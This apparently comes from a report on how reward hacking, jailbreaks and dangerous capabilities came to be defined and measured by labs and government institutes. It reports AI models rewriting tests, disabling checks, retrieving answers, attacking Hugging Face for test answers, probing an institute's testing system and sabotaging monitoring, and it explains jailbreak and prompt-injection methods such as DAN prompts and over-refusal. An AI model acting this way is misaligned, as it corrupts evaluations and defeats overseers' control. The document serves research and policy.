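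Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't help. But if the system has a limited number of policies to choose from, there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true reward.

This result covers the worst case, so it counts a measure as hackable even if no realistic training run would reach the bad policy. It also counts harmless disagreements. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on dishes and very well on human welfare, but there is no need to worry that training will produce one. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability by no means guarantees hacking, and in 2022 they could still write that developers had usually avoided it in practice.

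### From toy worlds to working models

That became harder to say once companies began training language models to reason at length and rewarding them for answers that a computer could check. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, each with one model from before this training and one from after. In every pair, the later model gamed its task more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms, and the increase was much larger on coding tasks than on others. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, because some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

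In 2025, while measuring how well new models write software, METR found models reward hacking by rewriting the tests or the scoring code, or by tracking down the answers used to check their work. METR varied the instructions to test whether the models had misunderstood the task. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original wording and also with an added request not to cheat. It fell to 70% with a request not to "reward hack", and rose to 95% when METR asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that the systems were aware that their behaviour went against users' intentions. That is a strong claim, since METR inferred awareness largely from the models' written reasoning, but the instructions make a simple misunderstanding unlikely.

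The same report describes a result similar to the ten-test example. METR ran an AI agent on a few real software tasks, and the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed human review. This could have happened without cheating, but the tests were still a poor guide to whether the code was usable.

Anthropic's November 2025 study *From Shortcuts to Sabotage* found that a model that learned to hack its rewards in training also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, although nobody had trained it to do these things. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. It worked better to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable, so that it was following instructions when it hacked. This method, known as inoculation prompting, has gaps, and researchers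 don't fully understand why it works. Still, the study gave labs a reason to treat hacking as a possible source of dangerous behaviour as well as a nuisance that spoils code.

MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, reviewed the evidence in September 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and then to cyberattacks. The software company Cursor had a second model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to get the answers to tests that OpenAI had set them. The models had already been exploiting one of OpenAI's internal systems for over two months. OpenAI discovered this after a crash,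 patched the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to use the same system.

The review is more cautious about whether the problem grows with capability. Results from Cursor and from one benchmark show that more capable models generally cheat more, with one model family as an exception in each. Results from another benchmark show the opposite.

Rogero also uses the term very broadly. The review applies it to a medical model that was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest scans but had partly learned to recognise which hospitals had more pneumonia patients. That model and the ones that attacked Hugging Face scored well for the wrong reason. A hospital can deal with its problem by using better data, but the attack called for security engineers and, arguably, a halt to the training.

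### How governments took up the problem

The phrase "reward hacking" appeared in an international standards document before any of these findings. ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI in safety-critical equipment in January 2024, and India adopted the text unchanged that June as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The phrase is in a note about how machine-learning engineers and safety engineers use "validation" to mean different things, as an example of how a model can finish training successfully and still be a bad product. The note contains no test, requirement or recommendation for companies.

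The US testing centre did much more with the idea in December 2025, when it was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI used language models to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating, and how people then checked every case that appeared successful. The cases fell into two categories. In *solution contamination*, a model finds information that reveals the answer. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring to get a high mark without doing the task.

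| Benchmark | Task | Type of cheating | Share of runs solved by cheating (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a hidden string in a hacking puzzle | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a past bug in real software | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a past bug in real software | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Attack a server through a known flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

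The individual cases are quite ordinary. GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough of a puzzle and copied the answer. GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular software flaw to make a server hang, but instead sent it endless random data until it stopped responding. OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair code that was failing a built-in check, but disabled the check instead.

These percentages cover only cheating that worked. CAISI found that attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a hidden string without solving the puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts at the task, but no guess was right. The table is reassuring about whether the scores can be trusted, but the failed guesses are better evidence of how these models behave when they get stuck.

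CAISI's account makes it unusually easy to trace how reward hacking reached the government. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, begins the background to the study with reward hacking in training and refers to developers' descriptions of it. It then turns to evaluators, whose automatic scoring has the same weakness as an automatic reward, and cites METR, the testing company Scale AI, and a joint project by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic. The problem therefore came to the government partly from labs and partly from outside testers who had seen it themselves.

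Developers treat reward hacking as a fault in what a model has learned, but the meaning changed when CAISI, which calls it "cheating", defined it in terms of the test. Under that definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task actually works, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. It doesn't matter whether the model understood, or should have understood, that a solution was unwelcome, and NIST treats willingness to violate the spirit of instructions as a separate issue. CAISI had neglected to tell models that they couldn't look up answers to the hacking puzzles, so a model could cheat without breaking any rule it had been given.

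One practical reason for this change is that outside testers usually get a finished model without a record of the rewards used to train it, so they can't show that the model learned a shortcut in training. They do have a record of what the model did in the test. Another reason is that NIST is a measurement agency and can fix a misleading score without a company's help.

The remedies changed accordingly. CAISI says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it will run coding tests offline, restrict internet access in hacking tests to approved sites, state its rules more clearly and use AI tools to review records. These steps are sensible because loopholes can inflate scores and give models that use them an unfair advantage over models that follow the rules. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, where models had been finding answers, scores dropped by about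 15%. But none of these steps changes the model, so they won't protect a customer if o4-mini disables a check in the customer's software.

Britain's institute, UK AISI, kept more of the original concern. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) opens by asking whether people can trust a model to do what they intended, and treats this as a question for users as well as testers. It defines cheating as going outside the scope of a task, or breaking its rules, to reach a goal by a shortcut. Because this definition is based on the model's actions, the institute can measure cheating as a propensity for its own sake. It used an automated monitor to look for cheating attempts in its hacking tests, and found some by every model it checked. The five models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute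 tried to cheat*, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs.

In one case, the institute had accidentally set an impossible task. The model tried to get into the institute's testing system by writing code and running it on an outside internet service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Asking models about their behaviour afterwards didn't help much either, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

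UK AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and suspects that the details of how a company trains its models matter a good deal. That explanation traces cheating to the developer, which the American account mostly does not do. Both institutes also worry that cheating makes test results less valid. UK AISI checks records by hand before it publishes results and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them, but checking takes time and there can be too much to check. In METR's software tests, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, and METR decided that the results were not a robust measure of what the model could do.

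The two governments now share methods for finding cheating. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with UK AISI and other evaluators. The paper's case studies use Inspect Scout, a free tool that UK AISI built with Meridian Labs. For detection, public bodies are writing the methods that others may adopt. UK AISI says the more fundamental fix would be to train models not to cheat, which only their developers can do.

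## Jailbreaks

The name "jailbreaking", unlike "reward hacking", came from customers who disliked a company's rules. Apple restricted the software that owners could run on the first iPhone, released in 2007, and hobbyists soon found ways around the restrictions. They called this jailbreaking because the phone confined programs to a closed-off area that programmers call a jail. These owners saw Apple's restrictions as the problem that jailbreaking solved. American officials partly agreed, and in 2010 the Librarian of Congress, who grants exemptions from part of US copyright law, allowed people to jailbreak phones to run software they had obtained legally.

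### From phones to chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. Within weeks, users on Reddit were sharing prompts called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", which asked the chatbot to play a character free of OpenAI's rules. Some users wanted dangerous information, but others wanted swearing, jokes or opinions that the chatbot would otherwise withhold. They borrowed the word "jailbreak" from phone owners and, like them, often thought the company was being overprotective.

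OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 also used the word "jailbreaks", in quotation marks, for inputs that still got the model to break the company's usage guidelines. Phone owners had used the word for a freedom they had won, but by then it described a flaw in the product.

Two academic papers followed in July 2023. Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, all at Berkeley, wrote *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (Steinhardt had also worked on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".) They gave two explanations for why jailbreaks work. One is that companies train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and these goals can conflict. The other is that models learn to refuse a narrower range of inputs than they can understand, so a model may understand a harmful request but answer it because it looks nothing like the ones it learned to refuse.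 They tested these ideas on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using harmful requests from the two companies' own safety testing, so the labs had largely chosen what counted as harmful.

Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* later that month. They worked at Carnegie Mellon, the Center for AI Safety and the Bosch Center for AI, and a later version added two researchers from Google DeepMind. They automated the search for jailbreaks on models that anyone can download, and the jailbreaks they found often worked on closed commercial models too. They also released their own set of about 500 harmful instructions, which other researchers could use to rerun the test.

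Labs now routinely include a heading for jailbreaks in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training and obtain harmful help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes one set of jailbreak tests with fixed prompts and another with longer conversations.

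### Jailbreaks and their neighbours

Suppose an airline builds a customer-service assistant on a lab's model. Several things could go wrong:

- A customer words a request so cleverly that the assistant writes malware, which the lab trained the model to refuse. This is a jailbreak.
- The assistant reads a web page where a stranger has hidden an instruction to send him the customer's booking details. This is *indirect prompt injection*. The customer did nothing wrong and is usually the victim.
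- A customer asks for a friendly message about a lost suitcase and uses it to defraud someone. This is ordinary misuse. The model had no reason to refuse, and the customer didn't have to get around any restriction.
- The assistant refuses to tell a nurse whether she can carry needles on board, because its rules treat all questions about needles as suspicious. Here the refusal policy is wrong, and the model is doing exactly what its developer trained it to do.

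The boundary between jailbreaks and prompt injection is blurry. If a customer types a message that overrides an airline's instructions and gets its assistant to promise a free flight, many people would call it *direct* prompt injection, even though the user is the attacker, as in a jailbreak. OpenAI tests hidden instructions separately from jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 out of 1 when the instructions arrived through connected services, and 0.910 when they arrived through search results and other software. Neither score measures how easily a customer could get the model to produce malware.

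The difference matters because stronger defences against jailbreaks can make a bad refusal policy worse, since the nurse can no longer get round it. OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, but concedes that they can hinder harmless users. It lets those users retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

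### How the word became official

NIST, the US standards agency, defined the term in January 2024 in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), which classified attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. The document, NIST AI 100-2, is voluntary guidance, but it was meant to give later standards a common language. A revised edition added two co-authors (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

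| | January 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What a jailbreak gets around | "safety and moderation features placed on LLMs by their creators" | "restrictions placed on model outputs", such as refusals |
| Kind of attack | Direct prompt injection | Direct prompting attack, a wider class that also includes direct prompt injection |
| Attacker's goal | Abuse, such as promoting hate speech or scaling up cyberattacks | "Misuse enablement", or getting around the technical restrictions of the system's owner |
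| Authors' employers | NIST, Northeastern University, Robust Intelligence | NIST, its US AI Safety Institute, UK AISI, Northeastern University, Cisco |

The new edition separates jailbreaks from prompt injection more clearly. It covers restrictions that the airline adds as well as those from the lab that trained the model.

The change in the attacker's goal is more important. The 2024 edition named particular harms, including discrimination and media that incites violence, so readers could see what the government was worried about. It also gave some weight to the owner's wishes, because it described abuse as turning a system away from its intended use. The 2025 edition defines the attacker's goal as getting around the owner's restrictions. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the same techniques tend to work on different models and for different kinds of misuse, so they can classify attacks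 "without specificity as to the particular kinds of misuse" that developers want to prevent. This is a reasonable way to classify attacks, but it leaves the developer to decide what to prevent.

Neither edition had an author who worked for a frontier lab. Two authors worked for Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, and moved to Cisco when it bought the company in 2024. The newer edition added Maia Hamin of the US institute, who later worked on CAISI's study of cheating, and Xander Davies of UK AISI. People in computer security have long defined a break-in as something the system's owner did not authorise, and this habit probably explains the wording better than pressure from the labs. The wording still suits the labs, and by 2025 both institutes were testing the labs' models with their cooperation.

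### How UK AISI measures safeguards

Most of UK AISI's published results concern *universal jailbreaks*. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work, Davies describes these as recipes that a person can reuse to get accurate, harmful information during a project that requires many exchanges with a model. A single toxic reply doesn't count. This standard is much more demanding than the one used for most screenshots of chatbot failures, and closer to what a person planning an attack would need.

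For UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, testers posed as attackers and tried to extract answers that violated each company's policies. They found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Every system failed, so the useful measure was how much work a jailbreak took. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later one took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute credits the improvement to extra layers of defence, such as programs that monitor conversations as they happen, and to companies' greater efforts to find and fix jailbreaks.

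This is real progress, but the comparison covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects. UK AISI found that other subjects were often much easier to attack, and that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Models that anyone can download were especially hard to protect, because users can remove the refusals and turn off any separate filters. The expert's time is also only an indirect measure of danger, because a novice would probably need far longer, and the figure doesn't show whether the model's answers were correct or whether a novice could use them.

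More capable models weren't reliably more resistant to attack. UK AISI used data from a public attack competition to compare models' resistance with their scores on a difficult science test. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences, so weak safeguards partly reflect how much the company chooses to spend on them.

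Expert hours may become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. UK AISI needs companies' cooperation for much of this work, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the two companies might stop cooperating.

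The research organisation FAR.AI measures effort in money instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two stronger models might still fail against an attacker with more money or time. UK AISI might well jailbreak a model that FAR.AI lists as having held, without contradicting FAR.AI's result.

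### One model, many success rates

A jailbreak success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack works. It can vary widely even for the same model.

Take an imaginary model and two sets of requests, one for dangerous biology and one for abusive messages. A single attempt gets past the refusal 1% of the time for biology and 10% of the time for abuse. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

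1 − (1 − p)^k.

With ten attempts, the rate for biology rises from 1% to about 10%, and the rate for abuse from 10% to about 65%.

The success rate also depends on who or what judges the answers. Suppose a simple program counts any answer other than a refusal as a success, but a biologist finds that only a fifth of the biology answers are accurate enough to help anyone. By the biologist's standard, the success rate for one attempt is 0.2%.

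| Requests | What counts as a success | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | An accurate, usable answer | 0.2% | 2% |
| Dangerous biology | Any answer | 1% | 10% |
| Equal mix of both | Any answer | 5.5% | 37% |
| Abusive messages | Any answer | 10% | 65% |

A company could truthfully advertise a jailbreak success rate of 0.2% while a critic truthfully reports 65%. Readers can't interpret either figure without knowing which requests were tested, how many attempts were made, and who or what judged the responses.

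Real attackers learn from failure, so their attempts aren't independent. Once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, the success rate can rise from nearly zero to nearly 100%, which is a good reason to measure how much effort it takes to find one.

Published figures show a similar spread. Cisco found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time with a single message and 11.16% of the time over several turns of conversation. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. The models look almost equally secure against single messages, but GPT-5.4 was more than twice as vulnerable over several turns. With single messages, the weaknesses were concentrated in a few subjects, including hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. Adding more requests for profanity would have raised the overall success rate without providing more information about how the models handle requests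 about weapons.

Automated judges also make mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 100 as harmful, it has about a 40% chance of reporting at least one successful jailbreak over 50 attempts, even if the model never helps the attacker. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its GPT-5.6 tests, where both the model and the automated grader have to stay reliable over many attempts. It treats the results as a rough guide to direction.

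Comparisons are more reliable when the tester keeps everything else fixed. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of improvement on those tests, but it doesn't establish that a real attacker would fail nine times out of ten, because OpenAI chose the requests and a real attacker can keep trying.

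### The developer's rules as the standard

UK AISI counts an answer as a jailbreak only if it violates the company's policies, so its count excludes any harm those policies permit, however serious.

If a company allows its chatbot to act as a devoted companion, for example, the count will not include a user who comes to depend on it, like the woman described earlier. But a novelist who persuades the same chatbot to write a gorier murder scene than the rules allow has jailbroken it, even if the scene harms no one.

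The standard for what counts as a jailbreak also changes when the company changes its policy. If the company decides to permit gory fiction, the novelist's request is no longer counted as a jailbreak, although the model may write the same scene. The standard can also differ between customers. OpenAI makes its models refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk. This is sensible, but it means that the same answer could be a safeguard failure for one user and normal service for another.

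Testers can reduce this dependence by writing their own requests and judging the harm directly. OpenAI grades answers in its GPT-5.6 jailbreak test by whether they meaningfully help someone do harm, but in its tests of ordinary disallowed content it checks answers against its policies.

Testers also have a practical reason to use the developer's rules. They need some standard for what counts as a failure, and the company's policy is written down and usually easy to apply. The company, the government and almost everyone else want a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, so it makes little difference whose rule the tester uses in that case. The criticism is much stronger for companionship, health advice or political persuasion, where a company may profit from conduct that other people consider harmful.

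The jailbreak framing has not stopped UK AISI from studying those subjects either. The same 2025 report found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and the institute runs randomised trials to measure emotional dependence. It has also examined whether chatbots persuade or misinform voters. It treats all of this as research on societal impacts, separate from its tests of safeguards, so a minister who asked only whether the safeguards were improving would hear about the 40-fold increase in effort but not about people who turn to AI for emotional support.

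UK AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, describes a similar gap in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It tested an early variant of the model with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, and the variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the gap was in one layer of protection. SecureBio would have missed it by counting only successful jailbreaks of the finished product.

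## Dangerous capabilities

How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing. A model with only a school-level knowledge of biology would be little help to someone making a weapon, even if it were easy to jailbreak. Testers therefore also measure what a model can do at its best when it doesn't refuse.

Very large harms are hard to cause, and even terrorist groups with money and determination often fail. A model therefore adds to this danger only if it supplies a skill that an attacker lacks, or if it could do the damage by itself. Testers can look for such skills before a model is released, so the company or a regulator can make the release depend on what they find. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm,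 assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions.

That assumption makes the first step much easier, because nobody has to predict which customer is a terrorist or prove that a model will behave well in every situation. It is also deliberately pessimistic. Many useful models will count as dangerous, because a model that finds security flaws for a bank's engineers can also find them for a thief. A company that wants to release such a model needs strong controls against misuse and good evidence that the model behaves as intended.

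### Capability, propensity, exposure and harm

A model's ability to work out why an attempt to grow a dangerous bacterium failed is a capability. Whether it gives a user that explanation is a matter of propensity. Exposure is who uses the model and where, such as fifty vetted researchers at a vaccine company or anyone with a phone, and harm is people falling ill.

Each of these can change while the others stay the same. Refusal training changes only the propensity, and releasing a model to the public changes only the exposure. A very capable model may have harmed nobody so far, either because its safeguards work or because no one has tried to misuse it.

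Capability, propensity, exposure and actual harm require different evidence. Testers with access to the model can measure capability in a few weeks. Propensity is harder to measure because good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. An outsider needs the company's customer records to measure exposure. Evidence of actual harm comes from doctors, police and, in the lawsuits over chatbots, courts.

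Regulators had mostly focused on exposure, meaning the settings in which AI is used. The draft EU AI Act, for example, classified particular uses of AI as high-risk. Shevlane and colleagues objected that a sufficiently dangerous model could do harm even in a setting that looked safe. They wanted regulators to assess both the setting and the model, but their paper focused on the model.

### Two papers from 2023

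Testing for dangerous capabilities had begun before *Model evaluation for extreme risks* appeared in May 2023. ARC Evals, the project that became METR, had already tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread and sustain themselves without human help. OpenAI and its outside testers had checked GPT-4's hacking skills and its ability to buy certain chemicals. The phrase was already in use too, as some of the people involved had held a one-day workshop on "dangerous capabilities evaluations" in February 2023.

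Shevlane and colleagues generalised the idea and listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation. They defined "extreme" risks as those with damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption to society. Their examples of such disruption include "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse", which makes their definition broader than most later ones.

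The paper left out two kinds of risk. One was a model doing an important job badly, which existing tests of accuracy could cover. The other was structural risk, which depends heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces. The paper said structural risk was important, but that testing a model would reveal less about it. That is a fair reason to leave it out of a paper about model tests, but a much weaker reason to leave it out of a government's agenda, and readers could easily apply the paper's scope to both.

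Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) based a proposal for legislation on the same idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They defined frontier AI models as highly capable general-purpose models that "could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. They thought the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have capabilities this dangerous. But developers couldn't reliably predict when such capabilities would arise, so the definition covers models that *could* have them, and regulators might start by looking at models trained with a very large amount of computing power.

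A risk assessment would then determine the release. The options ranged from no restrictions, through release with safeguards, to no release at all.

| | Shevlane and colleagues | Anderljung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 21 | 24 |
| Frontier labs | 13 (Google DeepMind 10, OpenAI 2, Anthropic 1) | 6 (OpenAI 4, Google DeepMind 2) |
| Other companies and law firms | None | 4 (Akin Gump 2, Microsoft 1, Cohere For AI 1) |
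| Centre for the Governance of AI | 2 | 4 |
| Universities, think tanks and other nonprofits | 6 (Alignment Research Center, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Cambridge, Montreal, Oxford, Toronto) | 10 (Harvard 2, Cambridge, Toronto, Washington, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Center for a New American Security and three others) |

Several authors had more than one affiliation. The table counts each person once, under a lab if they had a lab affiliation. One Harvard author worked on the second paper as a contractor for OpenAI.

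Lab employees were a majority of authors on the first paper and a quarter on the second. Seven people worked on both, only two of them at a lab. This looks like a small community that included the labs, with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation then based in Oxford, near the middle of it.

The second paper also doesn't read like ordinary lobbying. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and discussed licences and a supervisory authority with enforcement powers. A sceptic could reply that licences tend to suit companies that can afford them, but the proposals would still have given governments new power over the labs.

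### From a company's policy to two summits

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It was an early *frontier safety framework*, a lab's published policy that ties safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling pathogens. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release if a model's capabilities required safeguards that the company did not yet have.

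This policy covered fewer risks than either paper. Anthropic limited it to catastrophes that a model causes directly and that would not have happened without the model. It named two sources: misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and models that operate and copy themselves autonomously. Anthropic left misinformation and bias to other teams. In a footnote, it described "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" as important but out of scope.

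Anthropic's policy was only partly its own design. The company credited Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, who were developing the general scheme, and policy proposals emerging from governments. The British government was promoting a version called responsible capability scaling, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the government's support and presented the company's policy as an example. Six companies published their safety policies shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit, alongside a government paper on good practice, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. By that autumn, the companies and officials were drafting in response to one another, and it is difficult to say who was leading.

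In October 2023, the UK government published a paper on frontier AI that covered bias, job losses and damage to the information environment as well as misuse and loss of control, but it chose to focus the summit on misuse and loss of control. It said that it did not mean to minimise wider societal risks, and pointed to other international bodies already working on them.

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at Bletchley Park in November. The declaration first lists fairness, privacy, bias and human rights among the issues that governments need to address. It then describes the "particular safety risks" of frontier AI, and the signatories say they are especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. But their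 agenda for further work deals with the frontier risks rather than the issues listed first.

The declaration also loosened the link between "frontier" and "dangerous". Anderljung and colleagues had defined a frontier model by the harm it could do. The declaration defines one by how its general abilities compare with those of the best existing models, and it includes some specialised systems, which Anderljung and colleagues had excluded. The companies at the next summit, in Seoul, used almost the same definition. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the British government's introduction to the Bletchley summit, so in this case the labs took their wording from a government.

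Britain's new institute started with broad plans for testing. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its early tests would probably cover dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, safeguards and loss of control. The dual-use list included persuasion, disinformation and "weapons acquisition", which is also a category name in Shevlane and colleagues' list. Societal impacts included psychological effects and discrimination, and the institute expected to study some of these impacts after release, through usage data and incident reports.

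Three months later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) had set its priorities after "engagement across industry and academia". Its work on misuse now concentrated on chemistry, biology and cyberattacks. Societal impacts remained a priority, and the institute described a test unrelated to rare abilities, in which it asked a model for career advice for an imaginary teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time if the parents were wealthy, but 13% of the time if they were less well off, in which case it usually suggested becoming a historian.

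But the institute's first technical results on leading models, published in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The results did not cover societal impacts, but AISI still included them in the priorities it described that October, which included whether models can manipulate people's beliefs and whether their advice is safe. A later AISI list has separate headings for human influence and societal resilience.

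Two texts from the Seoul summit in May 2024 dealt with thresholds for severe risks. In one, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds beyond which a risk would be "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chooses which risks to cover, with input from governments, but must explain how it set its thresholds.

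Ministers from 27 countries and the EU named help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight as possible severe risks of AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

| Document | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Persuasion or disinformation | Evading human control | Effects on users and society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
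| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly out of scope |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Left to other policies |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Yes, plus radiological and nuclear | Yes | Left to other teams | Yes | Left to other teams |
| UK government risk paper, October 2023 | Yes, as "dual use science" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes, as "biotechnology" | Yes | Yes, as a risk that AI may amplify | Yes | Listed separately |
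| AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | Yes | Yes | Under autonomous systems | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Yes | Not named | As a way to evade oversight | Yes | Not named |

Weapons and loss of control are the only subjects in every row of the table. The concern about persuasion shifted from models that shape the public's beliefs, which worried Shevlane and colleagues, to models that might manipulate the people supervising them, which was the main form it took by the Seoul summit.

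These similarities don't prove that governments copied the labs. States worried about chemical and biological weapons long before language models existed, and the ministers in Seoul cited the treaties that ban them. A defence ministry would probably have put these weapons near the top of its list without Anthropic's influence. Autonomous replication is better evidence of influence, because it had no comparable history in government and entered official texts within about a year of ARC Evals' first tests. But ARC Evals was a nonprofit, which the labs had allowed to examine their models.

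### How a threshold works

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe.

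Suppose evaluators recruit 100 biology graduates and set them harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. If five of the first 50 succeed and 20 of the second 50 do, the model has raised the success rate from 10% to 40%. UK AISI calls this kind of study a human uplift evaluation. The policy sets no figure for "significant" help, so someone at the company has to decide whether a rise of 30 percentage points qualifies. They also have to decide whether success at the harmless tasks would carry over to a real weapon.

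For models past this threshold, Anthropic says it will maintain filters that block dangerous conversations, with exemptions for trusted users, pay people who report jailbreaks, and protect the models from theft. A higher threshold covers new kinds of weapons that could have consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world able to develop such weapons.

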